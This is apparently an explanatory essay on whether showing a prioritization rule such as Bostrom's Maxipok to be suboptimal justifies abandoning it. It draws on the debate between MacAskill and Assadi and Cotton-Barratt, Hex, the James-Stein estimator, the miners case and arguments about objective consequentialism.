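# When showing that a strategy is suboptimal justifies abandoning it in AI risk prioritization

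## The Maxipok rule and the objection to abandoning it

Maxipok is a rule for deciding which of the world's problems to work on first. It puts avoiding human extinction and comparable disasters ahead of other ways of helping humanity. Like the hospital practice of treating the most urgent patients first, it is a prioritization rule, a general instruction for dividing effort among possible projects without fully comparing them all. Critics of such rules often prove that people could do better than they do by following the rule, and conclude that people should abandon it. The same argument appears in disputes about pausing AI development, about interpretability research (the study of how AI models work inside) and about laws that apply above some threshold of computing power. It also appeared in a January 2026 dispute about Maxipok, where one reply questioned whether the existence of better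 actions justifies abandoning the rule.

Under the philosopher Nick Bostrom's Maxipok rule, people should make an "OK outcome" as likely as possible, and an outcome is OK if it involves no existential catastrophe. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) defines an existential catastrophe as one that either wipes out intelligent life from Earth too early or permanently ruins most of what that life could have become. Permanent stagnation therefore counts as an existential catastrophe even if civilization survives.

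Bostrom immediately qualified Maxipok, calling it at best "a rule of thumb or a prima facie suggestion", meaning one that holds unless something outweighs it. He wrote that it was "not a principle of absolute validity", since people have other moral ends, but that it was useful as "an aid to prioritization". In the same passage, though, he thought that reducing existential risk should be "a dominant consideration" whenever people act out of impersonal concern for humankind. He also warned against spending scarce altruism on "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy", so he was already using suboptimality to argue for Maxipok before it became an objection to the rule.

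In *Against Maxipok* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and Guive Assadi concluded that people who care about the long-term future should stop focusing on existential risk alone, because they can also improve that future without changing the chance of catastrophe. The full paper, Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), adds that Maxipok "can lead to suboptimal or even harmful decisions" and proposes a broader principle to replace it.

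They want people to pay attention to trajectory change, which is a lasting change in the value of the future that does not come from changing the chance of existential catastrophe. They expect much of it to come through lock-in, where values, institutions or distributions of power enter a state they are very unlikely to leave.

The reply appeared under their summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who look for the most effective ways of doing good. Its author was Cotton-Barratt, in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*. Before discarding Maxipok, he wrote, he would need to see "not just an existence proof, but practical guidelines for finding better things". He welcomed the suggestions that MacAskill and Assadi make, but found no direct argument that trying to pursue them would turn out better in expectation than trying to follow Maxipok. (He also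 objected that they had put a much stronger claim in the place of Bostrom's rule of thumb.)

The phrase "existence proof" comes from mathematics, where one can prove that something exists without identifying it. For example, one can prove that at least two people in any group of 367 share a birthday without finding out who they are. Similarly, someone who makes an existence claim about actions claims that a better action exists without specifying which one. An identified alternative is a specific action or rule that the decision-maker can carry out and compare with the present one. Cotton-Barratt was asking for identified alternatives, or at least a method of finding them.

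The answer affects how people direct their money and careers. Many longtermists, who regard influencing the long-term future as a key moral priority, name AI as the leading source of existential risk this century. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that if they are wrong, poverty, global health and climate change may become relatively more attractive causes. Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, described a shift already under way among longtermists towards risks that need not kill everyone, such as extreme concentration of power, and found little writing that gave long-run reasons for it. In reply, MacAskill reported a survey of 16 people at a February meeting on existential security. They ranked AI-enabled concentration of human power first, misaligned power-seeking AI second and biological risk fifth.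 He warned that the sample was tiny and probably skewed, and guessed that AI safety still gets ten to a hundred times the resources that power concentration does. Some of this shift is consistent with Maxipok, because a permanent global dictatorship would be an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived it.

### The basic terms in one example

A driver has two routes to work. The road over the bridge usually takes 20 minutes, but on one morning in ten the bridge is up for a ship, without warning, and the trip takes 70 minutes. The ring road always takes 30.

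The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability on the available evidence. For the driver, the value is travel time, and less is better. The bridge takes 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 70 = 25 minutes in expectation, and the ring road takes 30. Bostrom's case for Maxipok uses the same arithmetic. On his most conservative figure, an existential catastrophe would mean the loss of 10¹⁶ future lives. Lowering its probability by a millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸) would therefore save 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸, or a hundred million, lives in expectation.

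Now suppose the bridge is up this morning and the driver has no way of knowing it. Philosophers would say that the driver objectively ought to take the ring road, given all the facts, but subjectively ought to take the bridge, given the evidence the driver has. Bostrom illustrates the subjective sense with an empty cave, which is unsafe for anyone who cannot tell whether a hungry lion lives in it. He likewise takes the probabilities in Maxipok to be the confidence that an ideally reasonable observer should have on current evidence. So showing afterwards that a project chosen under Maxipok made no difference does not refute the rule.

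A criterion of rightness is the standard that makes an action right or wrong, whether or not anyone can apply it when choosing. Consequentialists judge actions by their results. One simple consequentialist criterion, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Plain Consequentialism, is that the right action is the one with the best overall consequences. A decision procedure is the method a person uses to choose, and people judge it by its results.

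A driver whose criterion is the shortest drive can pick the right road every morning and still get to work later, on average, than one who sometimes picks the wrong road, because finding out which road is right takes time. Calling the bridge office would always reveal the right road, but if the call takes six minutes, the average morning takes 6 + 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 30 = 27 minutes. Taking the bridge without calling averages 25 minutes. If the call took three minutes, the average with calling would fall to 24, and the call would be worth making.

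Consequentialists use this distinction to answer the charge that their theory defeats itself because people who try to apply it may predictably do worse than people who follow some other theory. Ord (2005), in *Consequentialism and decision procedures*, examines the reply that the theory is a criterion, and that people should decide in whatever way leads to the best outcome. Hooker, in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, argues that consequentialists should prescribe a procedure in which rules dominate. Quiggin (2003) criticized the distinction in *Word for Wednesday*. He quoted an encyclopedia's example, in which total return is the criterion of a good investment and buying an index fund may be the best procedure, and dismissed it with contempt. He doubted that hard-headed utilitarians like Jeremy Bentham would have advocated a criterion that nobody can apply.

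Bostrom's phrases "rule of thumb" and "aid to prioritization" describe a decision procedure. If Maxipok is one, it should be judged by how well people do using it compared with how well they would do using something else.

Satisficing means taking an option that meets a set standard, without searching for the best one. For example, a driver who only needs to be at work by nine, and who leaves early enough for either of two roads, can take whichever comes first. Learning of a faster road gives the driver no reason to change, because the driver only aims to arrive on time.

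### What "suboptimal" can mean

A suboptimal action or rule is worse than some available alternative. This can mean worse in fact, worse in expectation, or worse than an alternative somebody can name. The driver's habit of taking the bridge could be suboptimal in any of these senses.

On mornings when the bridge is up, the habit turns out worse than taking the ring road. On all the other mornings, it may still turn out worse than some other route. Suppose a retired taxi driver is certain that one of twelve back lanes takes 15 minutes and the other eleven take 40, but cannot remember which is the fast one. A faster way to work then exists every day, but a driver who picks a lane at random should expect to take about 38 minutes, far longer than the bridge takes.

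Suppose instead that the driver has a table of traffic counts for every street, and that the counts imply some route averages 22 minutes. On this evidence the habit is worse in expectation, but the driver can't act on that until somebody works through the table, which might take an evening or a month. If a colleague has done the work and recommends Mill Lane, which averages 22 minutes, the habit is worse than an identified alternative that the driver can try tomorrow.

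Cotton-Barratt wanted a better alternative to Maxipok, or a way to find one. MacAskill and Assadi provide one in a single hypothetical case, where forming a world government would remove a 1% risk of extinction but lower the value of all future civilization by 5%. Given those numbers, the safer option is worse, but governments and funders who make real decisions about AI have no such numbers.

This gives Maxipok's defenders little support, because the demand for guidelines applies to their rule as well. A commenter on the newsletter version of MacAskill and Assadi's summary complained that Maxipok is useful only to people who know how to reduce existential risk. Some think slowing AI development would reduce it. Others would continue development in the hope of learning to control AI before less careful developers build something dangerous. Someone who doesn't know which approach lowers the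 risk can accept Maxipok's goal and still not know what to do.

### Four responses to a flawed rule

Learning that a rule is suboptimal does not settle what to do about it. The people who follow it can admit all of its failures and still keep it unchanged. The driver knows that the bridge is sometimes up, but is right to keep taking it as long as no other available road, and no practical way of checking first, does better on average.

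Adding an exception to a rule is often better than either keeping the rule unchanged or abandoning it. If the harbour office posts ship times on a board that the driver passes anyway, then "take the bridge unless a ship is due" averages 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 30 = 21 minutes, which is faster than always taking the bridge or always taking the ring road. An exception helps only when people can easily recognise the exceptional case before they choose, as the board lets the driver do. Followers of Maxipok could add an exception for measures that increase safety but bring permanent authoritarian rule, but they would then have to judge, in advance and under pressure, which measures those are.

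People can also keep the rule while funding a search for a better one. *Beyond Maxipok*, an earlier essay, comes close to this position. It complements Maxipok's goal of avoiding existential catastrophe with a second target, bringing the world into the hands of a good process of reflection about what to do with the future. The essay advises against planning for any particular version of this process yet, since nobody understands what a good one requires. In the meantime, it recommends exploring that question and taking steps that look helpful under most answers, such as promoting truth-seeking and cooperation. Funding the search leaves less money for the work that the current rule favours.

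MacAskill and Assadi recommend replacing the Maxipok rule. Instead of minimizing existential risk, they would have people "avoid negative lock-in events, and improve any lock-ins that do occur" and work on "grand challenges", their name for events in which people's decisions raise or lower the expected value of the whole future by 0.1% or more. Replacing a rule requires more evidence than the other responses do. One bad result shows that a rule can fail, but to justify replacing it, a critic has to compare the two rules across the whole range of choices in which people would use them, including the mistakes people would make with the new one.

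### The inference from suboptimality to abandonment

MacAskill and Assadi offer a substitute, so their argument has more to it than a proof that Maxipok can fail. The bare inference, which Cotton-Barratt's reply puts in question, has no such addition. With R standing for any prioritization rule, it runs as follows:

1. People with limited time and knowledge follow R when they choose what to work on.
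2. In some of those choices, an available action is better than the one they reach by following R.
3. People should abandon a rule if, in some of their choices, an available action is better than the one they reach by following it.
4. Therefore, people should abandon R.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who wants to keep R has to reject one of them. If "better" means better in fact, premise 2 is true of nearly every rule people have used, and premise 3 would count just as heavily against any replacement. If "better" means better in expectation and identified in time to act on, premise 3 is considerably more plausible, but premise 2 is much harder to prove.

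## What a proof of suboptimality establishes

A critic can prove the second premise of this inference in a weak form, by showing that a better action exists, or in a strong form, by naming that action and measuring how much better it is. In disputes about AI, it is often unclear which the critic has done. Two mathematical examples, one a board game and the other a problem in statistics, have exact answers.

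### A winning strategy that nobody can play

Hex is a game for two players, Blue and Red, on a rhombus of hexagonal cells. Two opposite sides belong to Blue and the other two to Red. The players take turns putting a stone on any empty cell, starting with Blue, and the first to connect their two sides with an unbroken chain of their own stones wins. The mathematician John Nash used a strategy-stealing argument to prove that the first player can always force a win.

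The argument starts from the fact that Hex has no draws. On a full board exactly one player has a chain, because only a Red chain can keep Blue's two sides apart. Hex is also finite and involves no luck or hidden information. In any game with these properties, one player must have a winning strategy, meaning a plan that wins against every reply.

Nash also relied on the fact that an extra stone never hurts its owner, since it may fill a gap in the owner's chain but cannot break the chain.

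Suppose that the second player had a winning strategy. The first player could then steal it, as *Using Brouwer's fixed point theorem* (2014) describes, by putting a stone anywhere, ignoring it, and then playing as if moving second, using the symmetry of the board to swap the sides. If the stolen strategy calls for the cell under the ignored stone, the first player puts a stone on another empty cell and ignores that one instead. Both players would then have a winning strategy in the same game, which is impossible. So the second player has no winning strategy, and the first player must have one.

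The proof does not give the first player a single move to play. The only strategy in it is a winning strategy for the second player, which it shows cannot exist. The first player's choice of opening still matters. *New Hex Patterns for Fill and Prune* (Fabiano and Hayward, 2020) reports that on an 8×8 board, the cells c3 and d4 are winning openings, but the corner cell a1 loses. *On the Complexity of Connection Games* (2016) calls Nash's result an "ultra-weak solution" because it establishes which player can win without showing how.

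On a 3×3 board, a winning strategy is easy to find. Blue takes the centre, which touches two cells on each of Blue's sides. Whenever Red takes one cell of either pair, Blue takes the other, and wins with a chain of three stones. On larger boards, people have needed computers. Fabiano and Hayward report that every winning opening is known on boards up to 9×9, as are four on the 10×10 board, the largest for which anyone has found an explicit winning strategy. The first of those four took a program 63 days. On the 11×11 board, Demer and Selinger (2025), in *On 3-terminal positions in Hex*, give a winning strategy for a player who starts with two stones instead of one. Hayward (2023), in *Hex*, lists as a conjecture that opening in the centremost cell wins on every board. As recently as July 2026, Casco, Pacifico and Sanhueza (2026), in *Optimal Play in Hex on Finite and Infinite Boards*, wrote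 that Nash's theorem offers "not the slightest hint of how to actually play".

In principle, a computer could find the strategy for any board by checking every position. But each of the 121 cells on an 11×11 board can be blue, red or empty, which allows up to 3¹²¹, or about 5 × 10⁵⁷, arrangements. Demer and Selinger note that an efficient algorithm can tell who is winning from any position in Bridg-It, a similar game where players join dots across a board. Nobody has found such an algorithm for Hex, where the same problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory.

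So anyone who moves first on a 14×14 board and loses has provably made a mistake. If this player always opens in the centre, the proof gives them no reason to stop doing so, because the mistake may have come later and no other opening is known to be better.

### Estimating ten averages at once

In the statistical problem, the proofs came in stages, from the bare existence of something better to a formula that anyone can use.

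Suppose a health service wants to know how far the average wait at each of ten clinics is above or below a national target. It surveys each clinic once, and each result has a random error that follows a normal distribution with a variance of 1. The obvious estimate for each clinic is its own survey result. An estimator is a rule for turning data into estimates, and its risk here is the total squared error across all ten clinics, averaged over many repetitions of the survey. Each raw result contributes 1 to this total on average, so the raw results have a risk of 10, whatever the true waits are.

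An estimator is inadmissible if another estimator dominates it, meaning that the other's risk is never higher, whatever the true values are, and is lower for some of them. This is a demanding standard. A route to work that is faster on average may still be slower on certain kinds of days that the driver could describe in advance, such as days when the bridge stays down. A dominating estimator's risk is no higher than the other's for any possible set of true waits, so we can prefer it without knowing how probable each set is.

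In 1956 the statistician Charles Stein proved that the raw results are inadmissible when there are three or more averages to estimate. Write S for the sum of the squares of the survey results. Stein's better estimators multiply every result by

1 − b / (a + S),

where a and b are constants. As Brandwein and Strawderman (2012) summarize the result, such an estimator beats the raw results if b is "sufficiently" small and a sufficiently large. This identified a family of estimators with better ones in it, without giving values for the constants.

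James and Stein supplied the values in 1961, setting a to 0 and b to p − 2 for p averages. The ten clinics' results are therefore all multiplied by 1 − 8/S. If S is 40, every result shrinks by a fifth. Shrinking helps because random errors inflate S, which for ten clinics is on average 10 higher than the sum of the squares of the true deviations.

A formula that Stein published later, given in *A new perspective on dominating the James–Stein estimator* (Maruyama and Takemura, 2025), makes the gain easy to calculate. For ten averages, the risk of the James-Stein estimator is 10 minus 64 times the average value of 1/S. Since 1/S is always positive, the risk is always below 10, which is the risk of the raw results. If all ten clinics are exactly on target (statisticians call this point the origin), the average of 1/S is 1/8 and the risk is 10 − 64/8 = 2. The gain shrinks as the clinics move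 away from the target. The risk is about 6.2 if each clinic is one minute off, and about 9.4 if each is a little over three minutes off.

The gain also appears in real data. The statisticians Efron and Morris applied Stein's rule and its generalizations to problems including predicting baseball averages and estimating rates of the infection toxoplasmosis. The mean squared error was less than half that of the ordinary sample means.

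However, "better" here means a lower total error. If nine clinics are on target and the tenth is five minutes over, the estimator typically lowers the tenth clinic's result by more than a minute. A patient who cares only about that clinic should prefer the raw figure. A proof that a rule is suboptimal by one measure does not necessarily give someone with a different goal a reason to abandon it.

### Using a rule that is known to be beatable

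The James-Stein estimator is obviously flawed when its multiplier is negative. If S is 4, for example, the multiplier is 1 − 8/4 = −1, so a clinic that measured half a minute slow gets an estimate of half a minute fast. Baranchik showed in 1964 that replacing every negative multiplier with zero gives an estimator that dominates the original. With ten clinics all on target, this positive-part estimator has a risk of about 1.3, compared with 2 for the original.

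The positive-part estimator is inadmissible too. According to *Improving on the James-Stein Positive-Part Estimator* (Shao and Strawderman, 1994), this follows from results Brown published in 1971, and people had assumed it much earlier. Every admissible estimator in this problem is a smooth function of the data, but the positive-part estimator has a kink where its multiplier reaches zero. This proves that another estimator dominates it, but rounding off the kink arbitrarily may make the estimator worse.

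Finding an estimator that dominates the positive-part estimator was hard. Statisticians often prove that one estimator dominates another by calculating estimates of the two risks from the data and showing that one is lower for every possible data set. Results that Bock and Brown obtained in 1988 imply that this method cannot show that any estimator dominates the positive-part estimator. Shao and Strawderman gave an explicit estimator that does so in 1994, 23 years after Brown's 1971 results.

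An estimator can dominate another by lowering the risk by only a billionth everywhere. But calculating a ceiling on the gain does not require knowing anything about the new estimator. Suppose the clinics' true deviations follow a normal distribution around zero with a standard deviation of 3 minutes. A statistician who knew this would shrink every result by a tenth and have an average risk of 9, the lowest possible. The James-Stein estimator, which does not use this knowledge, averages 9.2, and the positive-part version does at least as well. So no rival, including Shao and Strawderman's, can lower the positive-part estimator's average risk by more than 0.2, or about 2%. The ceiling is higher when the clinics are closer to the target. With a standard deviation of 1 minute, the positive-part estimator averages about 5.85 and the best possible average is 5.

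Statisticians kept using the positive-part estimator both before and after 1994. *Excess Optimism* (2016) uses it as a standard benchmark and mentions in brackets that other estimators dominate it. *Improving the James-Stein estimator via q-number shrinkage* (2026) describes its use in wavelet analysis, which splits a signal into components of different frequencies, and proposes a smooth formula as a better fit for that work.

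A critic in 1980 could have told statisticians to abandon the positive-part estimator because it was provably suboptimal. The proof was correct, but following the advice would have made their estimates worse, because the obvious replacements were the original James-Stein estimator and the raw results, and the positive-part estimator dominates both.

### A ladder of claims

These results support four different claims, each harder to establish than the one before: that some better option exists, that a better option lies in a known class, that a particular option is better, and that this option is better by a measured amount.

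Someone who knows only that a better option exists should stop calling the present one the best, and may have reason to look for the better one. A ceiling on the possible gain, like the 2% for the clinics, helps them decide whether looking is worthwhile. Sometimes people can act just on knowing that a better option exists. Hex players know that moving first is an advantage, in theory and in practice, so in competitions they let the second player swap colours after the first move, which makes the game fairer without anyone needing to know the winning strategy.

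Knowing that a class contains a better option narrows the search but does not justify picking a member of the class at random. In Stein's family, setting a to 0 and b to 24 gives an estimator with a risk of 34 when all ten clinics are on target, more than three times the risk of the raw results. If the choice recurs and mistakes do little harm, people can try the members one by one. The driver looking for the one fast lane among twelve could try a new lane each morning. On average, this would mean five or six slow mornings, each 15 minutes longer than the bridge route's average, for a total loss of about 82 minutes. The fast lane would then save 10 minutes a day and make up the loss in under two weeks. Trial and error would not help the rescuer in the miners case, a thought experiment in moral philosophy. The rescuer knows that blocking one of two shafts would save everyone but cannot tell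 which, and has only one chance.

Once someone names a better option, people can compare it with their current strategy and switch. If the option dominates, as the James-Stein estimator dominates the raw results, they can switch without any opinion about how the world is. Outside mathematics, a named alternative is usually better only under some assumptions, so people also have to judge how likely those assumptions are. For example, MacAskill and Assadi name a principle to replace Maxipok, but they do not show that people would do better with it whatever the true level of existential risk.

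Measuring the margin lets people compare it with the effort of changing. A health service that adopts the James-Stein estimator has to explain to each clinic why its published wait differs from the one in the survey, and why the figure depends on nine other clinics. If the clinics are all close to the target, the change cuts the total error by up to 80%, which is probably worth the explaining. If they are typically three minutes off, it cuts the error by about 6%, and the service could reasonably keep publishing the raw results, even knowing that they are inadmissible.

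## Knowing that a better act exists without knowing which

The rescuer in the miners case knows that some option is better than playing safe, but should play safe anyway. Donald Regan published a case of this kind in 1980, and Derek Parfit introduced the miners in an unpublished 1988 manuscript. Philosophers have since used it to argue about what people ought to do when they lack important facts.

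### The miners and the drugs

In *Knowledge of Objective ‘Oughts’*, Muñoz and Spencer describe a flooding quarry with 100 miners in shaft A and nobody in shaft B. The rescuer thinks the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft. Blocking shaft A would save all of them. Blocking shaft B would send all the water into shaft A and drown them all. If the rescuer blocks neither, both shafts partly flood and 10 miners die.

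| Action | Saved if the miners are in A | Saved if the miners are in B | Expected number saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Block B | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Block neither | 90 | 90 | 90 |

The rescuer should block neither shaft. Kaczmarek and Lloyd, in *Moral Uncertainty, Pure Justifiers, and Agent-Centred Options*, quote Parfit's calculation that this saves 90 miners in expectation, compared with 50 for blocking either shaft, and add that few people disagree. But the rescuer knows before acting that blocking one of the shafts would save more miners than blocking neither. Over 100 such disasters, rescuers who always left both shafts open would miss the best option every time, yet they would save 9,000 people, while rescuers who guessed would save about 5,000.

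The case is therefore a counterexample to the third premise of the inference from suboptimality to abandonment, at least when "better" means better in fact. Rescuers who follow the rule "leave both shafts open if you can't tell where the miners are" know that they always pass up a better action, but they should still keep the rule.

The James-Stein estimator beats the raw results whatever the true values are. In the mine, something is also better than blocking neither wherever the miners are, but what that something is depends on where they are. Write V(a, s) for the value of act a if the facts are s, and c for the current choice. The two claims differ only in the order of their parts:

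- Estimators: there is an a such that, for every s, V(a, s) > V(c, s).
- Miners: for every s, there is an a such that V(a, s) > V(c, s).

The claim about miners, unlike the claim about estimators, doesn't identify an alternative to switch to. It can be true even when the current choice is the best in expectation.

Frank Jackson's 1991 drug case is a medical version of this problem. A doctor can treat a patient's skin complaint with drug A, which will relieve it without curing it. One of two other drugs, B and C, would cure the patient and the other would kill the patient, but the doctor cannot tell which is which. The doctor should prescribe drug A, even while knowing that one of the other two would be better.

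Both cases refute what Muñoz and Spencer call Negative Link, the principle that a person never subjectively ought to do something they know is objectively wrong. Muñoz and Spencer count any act other than the best as objectively wrong, since only the number of lives saved matters in these cases. The cases also show that people should not always pick the act most likely to be objectively right. A person should block neither shaft, even though blocking shaft A has a 50% chance of being objectively right and blocking neither has no chance.

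### When a guess is worth making

The rescuer should sometimes guess. Suppose that a guess does better than the safe option by an amount g if it is right, and worse by an amount l if it is wrong. If q is the probability that it is right, the expected gain from switching is

qg − (1 − q)l.

This is positive only if q is greater than l/(g + l). In the miners case, a right guess saves 10 more people than blocking neither and a wrong guess saves 90 fewer, so the threshold is 90/(10 + 90) = 0.9.

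Suppose the rescuer hears tapping and becomes 80% confident that the miners are in shaft A. The rescuer now knows much more about which act is best, but should still block neither, because blocking A would save only 80 people in expectation. At 95% confidence, the rescuer should block A. A rescuer who could find out for certain where the miners are would save 10 more people than by blocking neither, so the search is worthwhile only if it causes fewer than 10 deaths.

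The threshold depends only on the ratio of the loss to the gain. *Ifs and Oughts* (Kolodny and MacFarlane 2010) made well known a version with ten miners, in which one miner dies if neither shaft is blocked. The threshold there is again 0.9. The doctor's threshold is much higher. If, compared with partial relief, death is 999 times as bad as a complete cure is good, the doctor would have to be more than 99.9% sure which drug was the cure.

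The same formula shows when it is enough to know that a better act exists. If exactly one of n alternatives is better than the safe option, the most likely one has a probability of at least 1/n. Picking it is worthwhile whenever 1/n is greater than l/(g + l), or equivalently, whenever g is greater than (n − 1) times l. With two shafts, the possible gain has to be greater than the possible loss. If leaving both shafts open saved only 40 miners, a right guess would save 60 more and a wrong one 40 fewer. The rescuer should then block a shaft, even if a coin toss decides which, because that saves 50 miners in expectation wherever they are.

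The driver with twelve back lanes is far from meeting this condition. Each of the eleven slow lanes takes 15 minutes longer than the bridge, so a single blind try would be worthwhile only if the fast lane, which saves 10 minutes, saved more than 11 × 15 = 165.

Funders can face the same choice as the rescuer. Suppose a foundation supports two approaches to making AI systems safe, knowing that only one can work, and half the budget is enough to get 90% of the benefit from the one that works. Splitting the money guarantees 90% of the benefit, while putting everything on one approach yields either all of it or none. Splitting is certain to waste half the money, but the foundation should still do it unless it becomes more than 90% confident in one approach.

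All of these calculations assume that people care only about the expected total, and that they can put a single number on q.

### Knowing only part of what one ought to do

Giving up Negative Link seems to leave a more modest principle intact, which Muñoz and Spencer call Positive Link: if a person knows that they objectively ought to do something, then they subjectively ought to do it. If the rescuer knew that they objectively ought to block shaft A, for example, they would have no reason to hesitate. But Muñoz and Spencer argue that the miners case refutes this principle too:

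1. The rescuer knows that they objectively ought to block shaft A or that they objectively ought to block shaft B, depending on where the miners are.
2. Blocking either one involves blocking a shaft.
3. If a person objectively ought to do X, and doing X involves doing Y, then the person objectively ought to do Y.
4. So the rescuer knows that they objectively ought to block a shaft.
5. But the rescuer subjectively ought not to block a shaft.

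The third step is the principle of monotonicity. Someone who ought to go to Paris ought to go to France, and someone who ought to call their aunt ought to call someone. Muñoz and Spencer point out that monotonicity follows from the standard account of what "ought" means, on which a person ought to do X if they do X in all the best situations open to them. If they go to Paris in all of these situations, they also go to France in all of them.

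Their other linguistic argument uses negation. "You don't have to wear a tie or a scarf" implies "You don't have to wear a tie." If that is right, having to wear a tie must imply having to wear a tie or a scarf, as monotonicity predicts.

Some philosophers reject monotonicity because of cases where it sounds wrong. If a person ought to post a letter, it seems to follow that they ought to post it or burn it. Muñoz and Spencer answer that "post it or burn it" may only suggest, without strictly implying, that either would do. In a harder case, a journal invites Professor Procrastinate to review a book. It would be best for the professor to accept and write the review. But after accepting, the professor would never write it, which would be worse than declining. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, who devised the case, conclude that the professor ought to accept and write, but ought not to accept.

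Someone who agrees with them can treat the mine case in the same way. On this view, whether a rescuer ought to block a shaft depends on which shaft they would actually block. If they would pick the empty one, it is false that they ought to block a shaft, even though they ought to block shaft A. Rescuers don't know whether they would pick correctly, so they don't know that they ought to block a shaft, which resolves the puzzle.

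Muñoz and Spencer reply that the objective ought concerns what a person should do given full knowledge, and that a rescuer with full knowledge should clearly block a shaft. Their reply does not settle the matter, because telling the rescuer the facts also changes which shaft the rescuer would block. The dispute is partly about how to use the word "ought", and neither side thinks the ignorant rescuer should block a shaft.

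The puzzle matters more for advice. If the rescuer asks which shaft to block, someone who knows the answer should reply "Shaft A." If the rescuer only asks whether to block a shaft, Muñoz and Spencer think that "yes" is bad advice unless the adviser can also name the shaft. An adviser as ignorant as the rescuer should recommend blocking neither. *A Partition-Based Semantics for Deontic Modals* (2026) considers a rescuer who has decided to block neither, and an adviser who replies that the rescuer ought to block shaft A. The rescuer has good reason to listen if the adviser knows more, because the advice names a specific act.

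Critics of prioritization rules are in the same position as the adviser. They may be right that everyone who follows a rule should be working on something else, but this advice is no more useful than "block a shaft" unless they also say what to work on instead or how to find it.

Positive Link would hold in the mine case if it applied only to fully specific acts, such as blocking shaft A. Muñoz and Spencer show that this restriction would exclude useful knowledge. In another of their examples, an avalanche has trapped 100 climbers in one of two caves, with equal probability. A rescue leader must decide which cave to send the team to first and whether to send snowmobiles. Fifty climbers will die if the team goes to the wrong cave first, and another 10 will die if it goes without snowmobiles.

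| | Right cave first | Wrong cave first |
|---|---|---|
| With snowmobiles | 100 saved | 50 saved |
| Without snowmobiles | 90 saved | 40 saved |

The leader does not know the best complete plan, but should obviously send the snowmobiles, because they save 10 more people whichever cave the team visits first. Blocking a shaft, by contrast, is better or worse depending on the shaft. Muñoz and Spencer conclude that knowing how much good an option does guides people in such cases, and that merely knowing they objectively ought to choose it is not enough.

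They qualify even this in a note. Suppose the leader has a record of picking the wrong cave 90% of the time when sending snowmobiles, and only half the time otherwise. Sending them then saves 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 50 = 55 people in expectation, while leaving them behind saves 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 40 = 65. If the record is a reliable guide to this case, the leader should leave them behind. A change that helps when everything else is held fixed may do harm if making it affects the other choices.

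A critic can therefore give useful advice without knowing the best strategy. The critic only needs to identify a change that would improve whatever people are likely to do otherwise, as long as making it does not lead them to do the rest worse.

### Whether people can do what they cannot identify

The second premise of the inference is that a better action is available. Howard-Snyder (1997), in *The Rejection of Objective Consequentialism*, gives a reason to doubt that an action is available, in the relevant sense, to someone who cannot identify it. She argues against objective consequentialism, the theory that people ought to do whatever will in fact have the best consequences.

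She imagines playing chess against the former world champion Anatoly Karpov. She is free to make any legal moves she likes, and at least one series of moves would beat him. Still, she cannot beat Karpov. She thinks people are in the same position when they try to produce the best consequences, since they can perform the act that would do so but have no idea which act it is. Her argument runs as follows:

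1. If objective consequentialism is true, people always ought to produce the best consequences available.
2. People ought to do something only if they can do it.
3. People often cannot produce the best consequences available, because they do not know how.
4. Therefore, objective consequentialism is false.

The argument depends on what it takes to be able to do something. According to Howard-Snyder, a person can do it only if choosing to do it would at least make success very likely. The tennis champion Pete Sampras could serve an ace against most players, even though he sometimes failed, but a beginner who beat the chess champion Karpov by luck would still not have had the ability to beat him. If an opponent insists that a lucky winner did have that ability, Howard-Snyder is willing to concede that objective consequentialism has about one chance in a billion of being true.

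She also cites the logician Mark Brown, who argued that someone can be able to do A or B without being able to do either one in particular. For example, a person can draw a red or black card from a shuffled deck, but cannot draw a red card at will. Likewise, the first player on a 14×14 Hex board has a winning strategy but cannot choose to win.

Carlson (1999), in *The Oughts and Cans of Objective Consequentialism*, doubted that people lack this ability. He compared the search for the best consequences to opening a safe without knowing its ten-digit combination. A person can dial any ten digits, including the right ones, and dialling the right ones would open the safe. On one reasonable account of ability, the person can therefore open the safe.

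Carlson also argued that the theory survives even if people can't produce the best consequences in Howard-Snyder's sense. It requires only a particular act that people can perform, such as dialling 448-961-5237, and not also an act of the general type "producing the best consequences".

Qizilbash (1999), in a comment also called *The Rejection of Objective Consequentialism*, agreed that Howard-Snyder had not taken this kind of defence seriously enough. A consequentialist can restrict the theory to acts that people are able to perform. But he thought that the principle that "ought" implies "can" still counts against the restricted theory, and also against subjective consequentialism, which judges acts by the consequences people could expect. One of his concerns was that a theory that ignores human weakness is unlikely to give a plausible standard of right and wrong for human beings, even if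 nobody uses the theory to make decisions.

Howard-Snyder defended her argument in *Response to Carlson and Qizilbash* (1999). She had already objected that a theory requiring only particular acts would be unattractive because it would give people a huge list of duties with nothing obvious in common. One person would have to open with a certain pawn, another would have to check their email, and a third would have to take two steps to the left.

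Andrić (2016) agreed with Howard-Snyder about ability and with Carlson about objective consequentialism. If being free to make the right movements were enough for ability, anyone who can type could write an article explaining how to cure AIDS, since some sequence of keystrokes would produce one. That is absurd, so people often cannot produce the best consequences. But objective consequentialism does not require them to. It gives the conditions that make an act obligatory, and meeting those conditions is not a further duty. Howard-Snyder's only duty at the chessboard is to play the winning moves, and they are her duty because they would have the best consequences. The same explanation applies to every item on the huge list, so the list is not arbitrary.

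Andrić's defence of objective consequentialism seems successful, but it makes the theory harder to use against a prioritization rule. It preserves the theory as an account of which acts are right by denying that the theory requires people to find them. A critic who shows that followers of a rule performed the wrong acts, in this sense, has not yet shown that they could have chosen better by adopting another policy.

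The critic can use "available" in either sense, but has to use the same one throughout. If an action is available whenever people are free to make the right movements, better actions are nearly always available, but knowing this does not enable people to choose one. If an action is available only when people who decided to do it would probably succeed, the critic has to describe a decision that people could make. This requirement is close to Cotton-Barratt's demand for practical guidelines.

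### Better alternatives to almost every act

Only three options matter in the mine, but people in real life have vastly more. Wiland (2005), in *Monkeys, Typewriters, and Objective Consequentialism*, argued that one of these options would almost certainly have better consequences than whatever a person does. He concluded that if objective consequentialism is true, people almost never act rightly.

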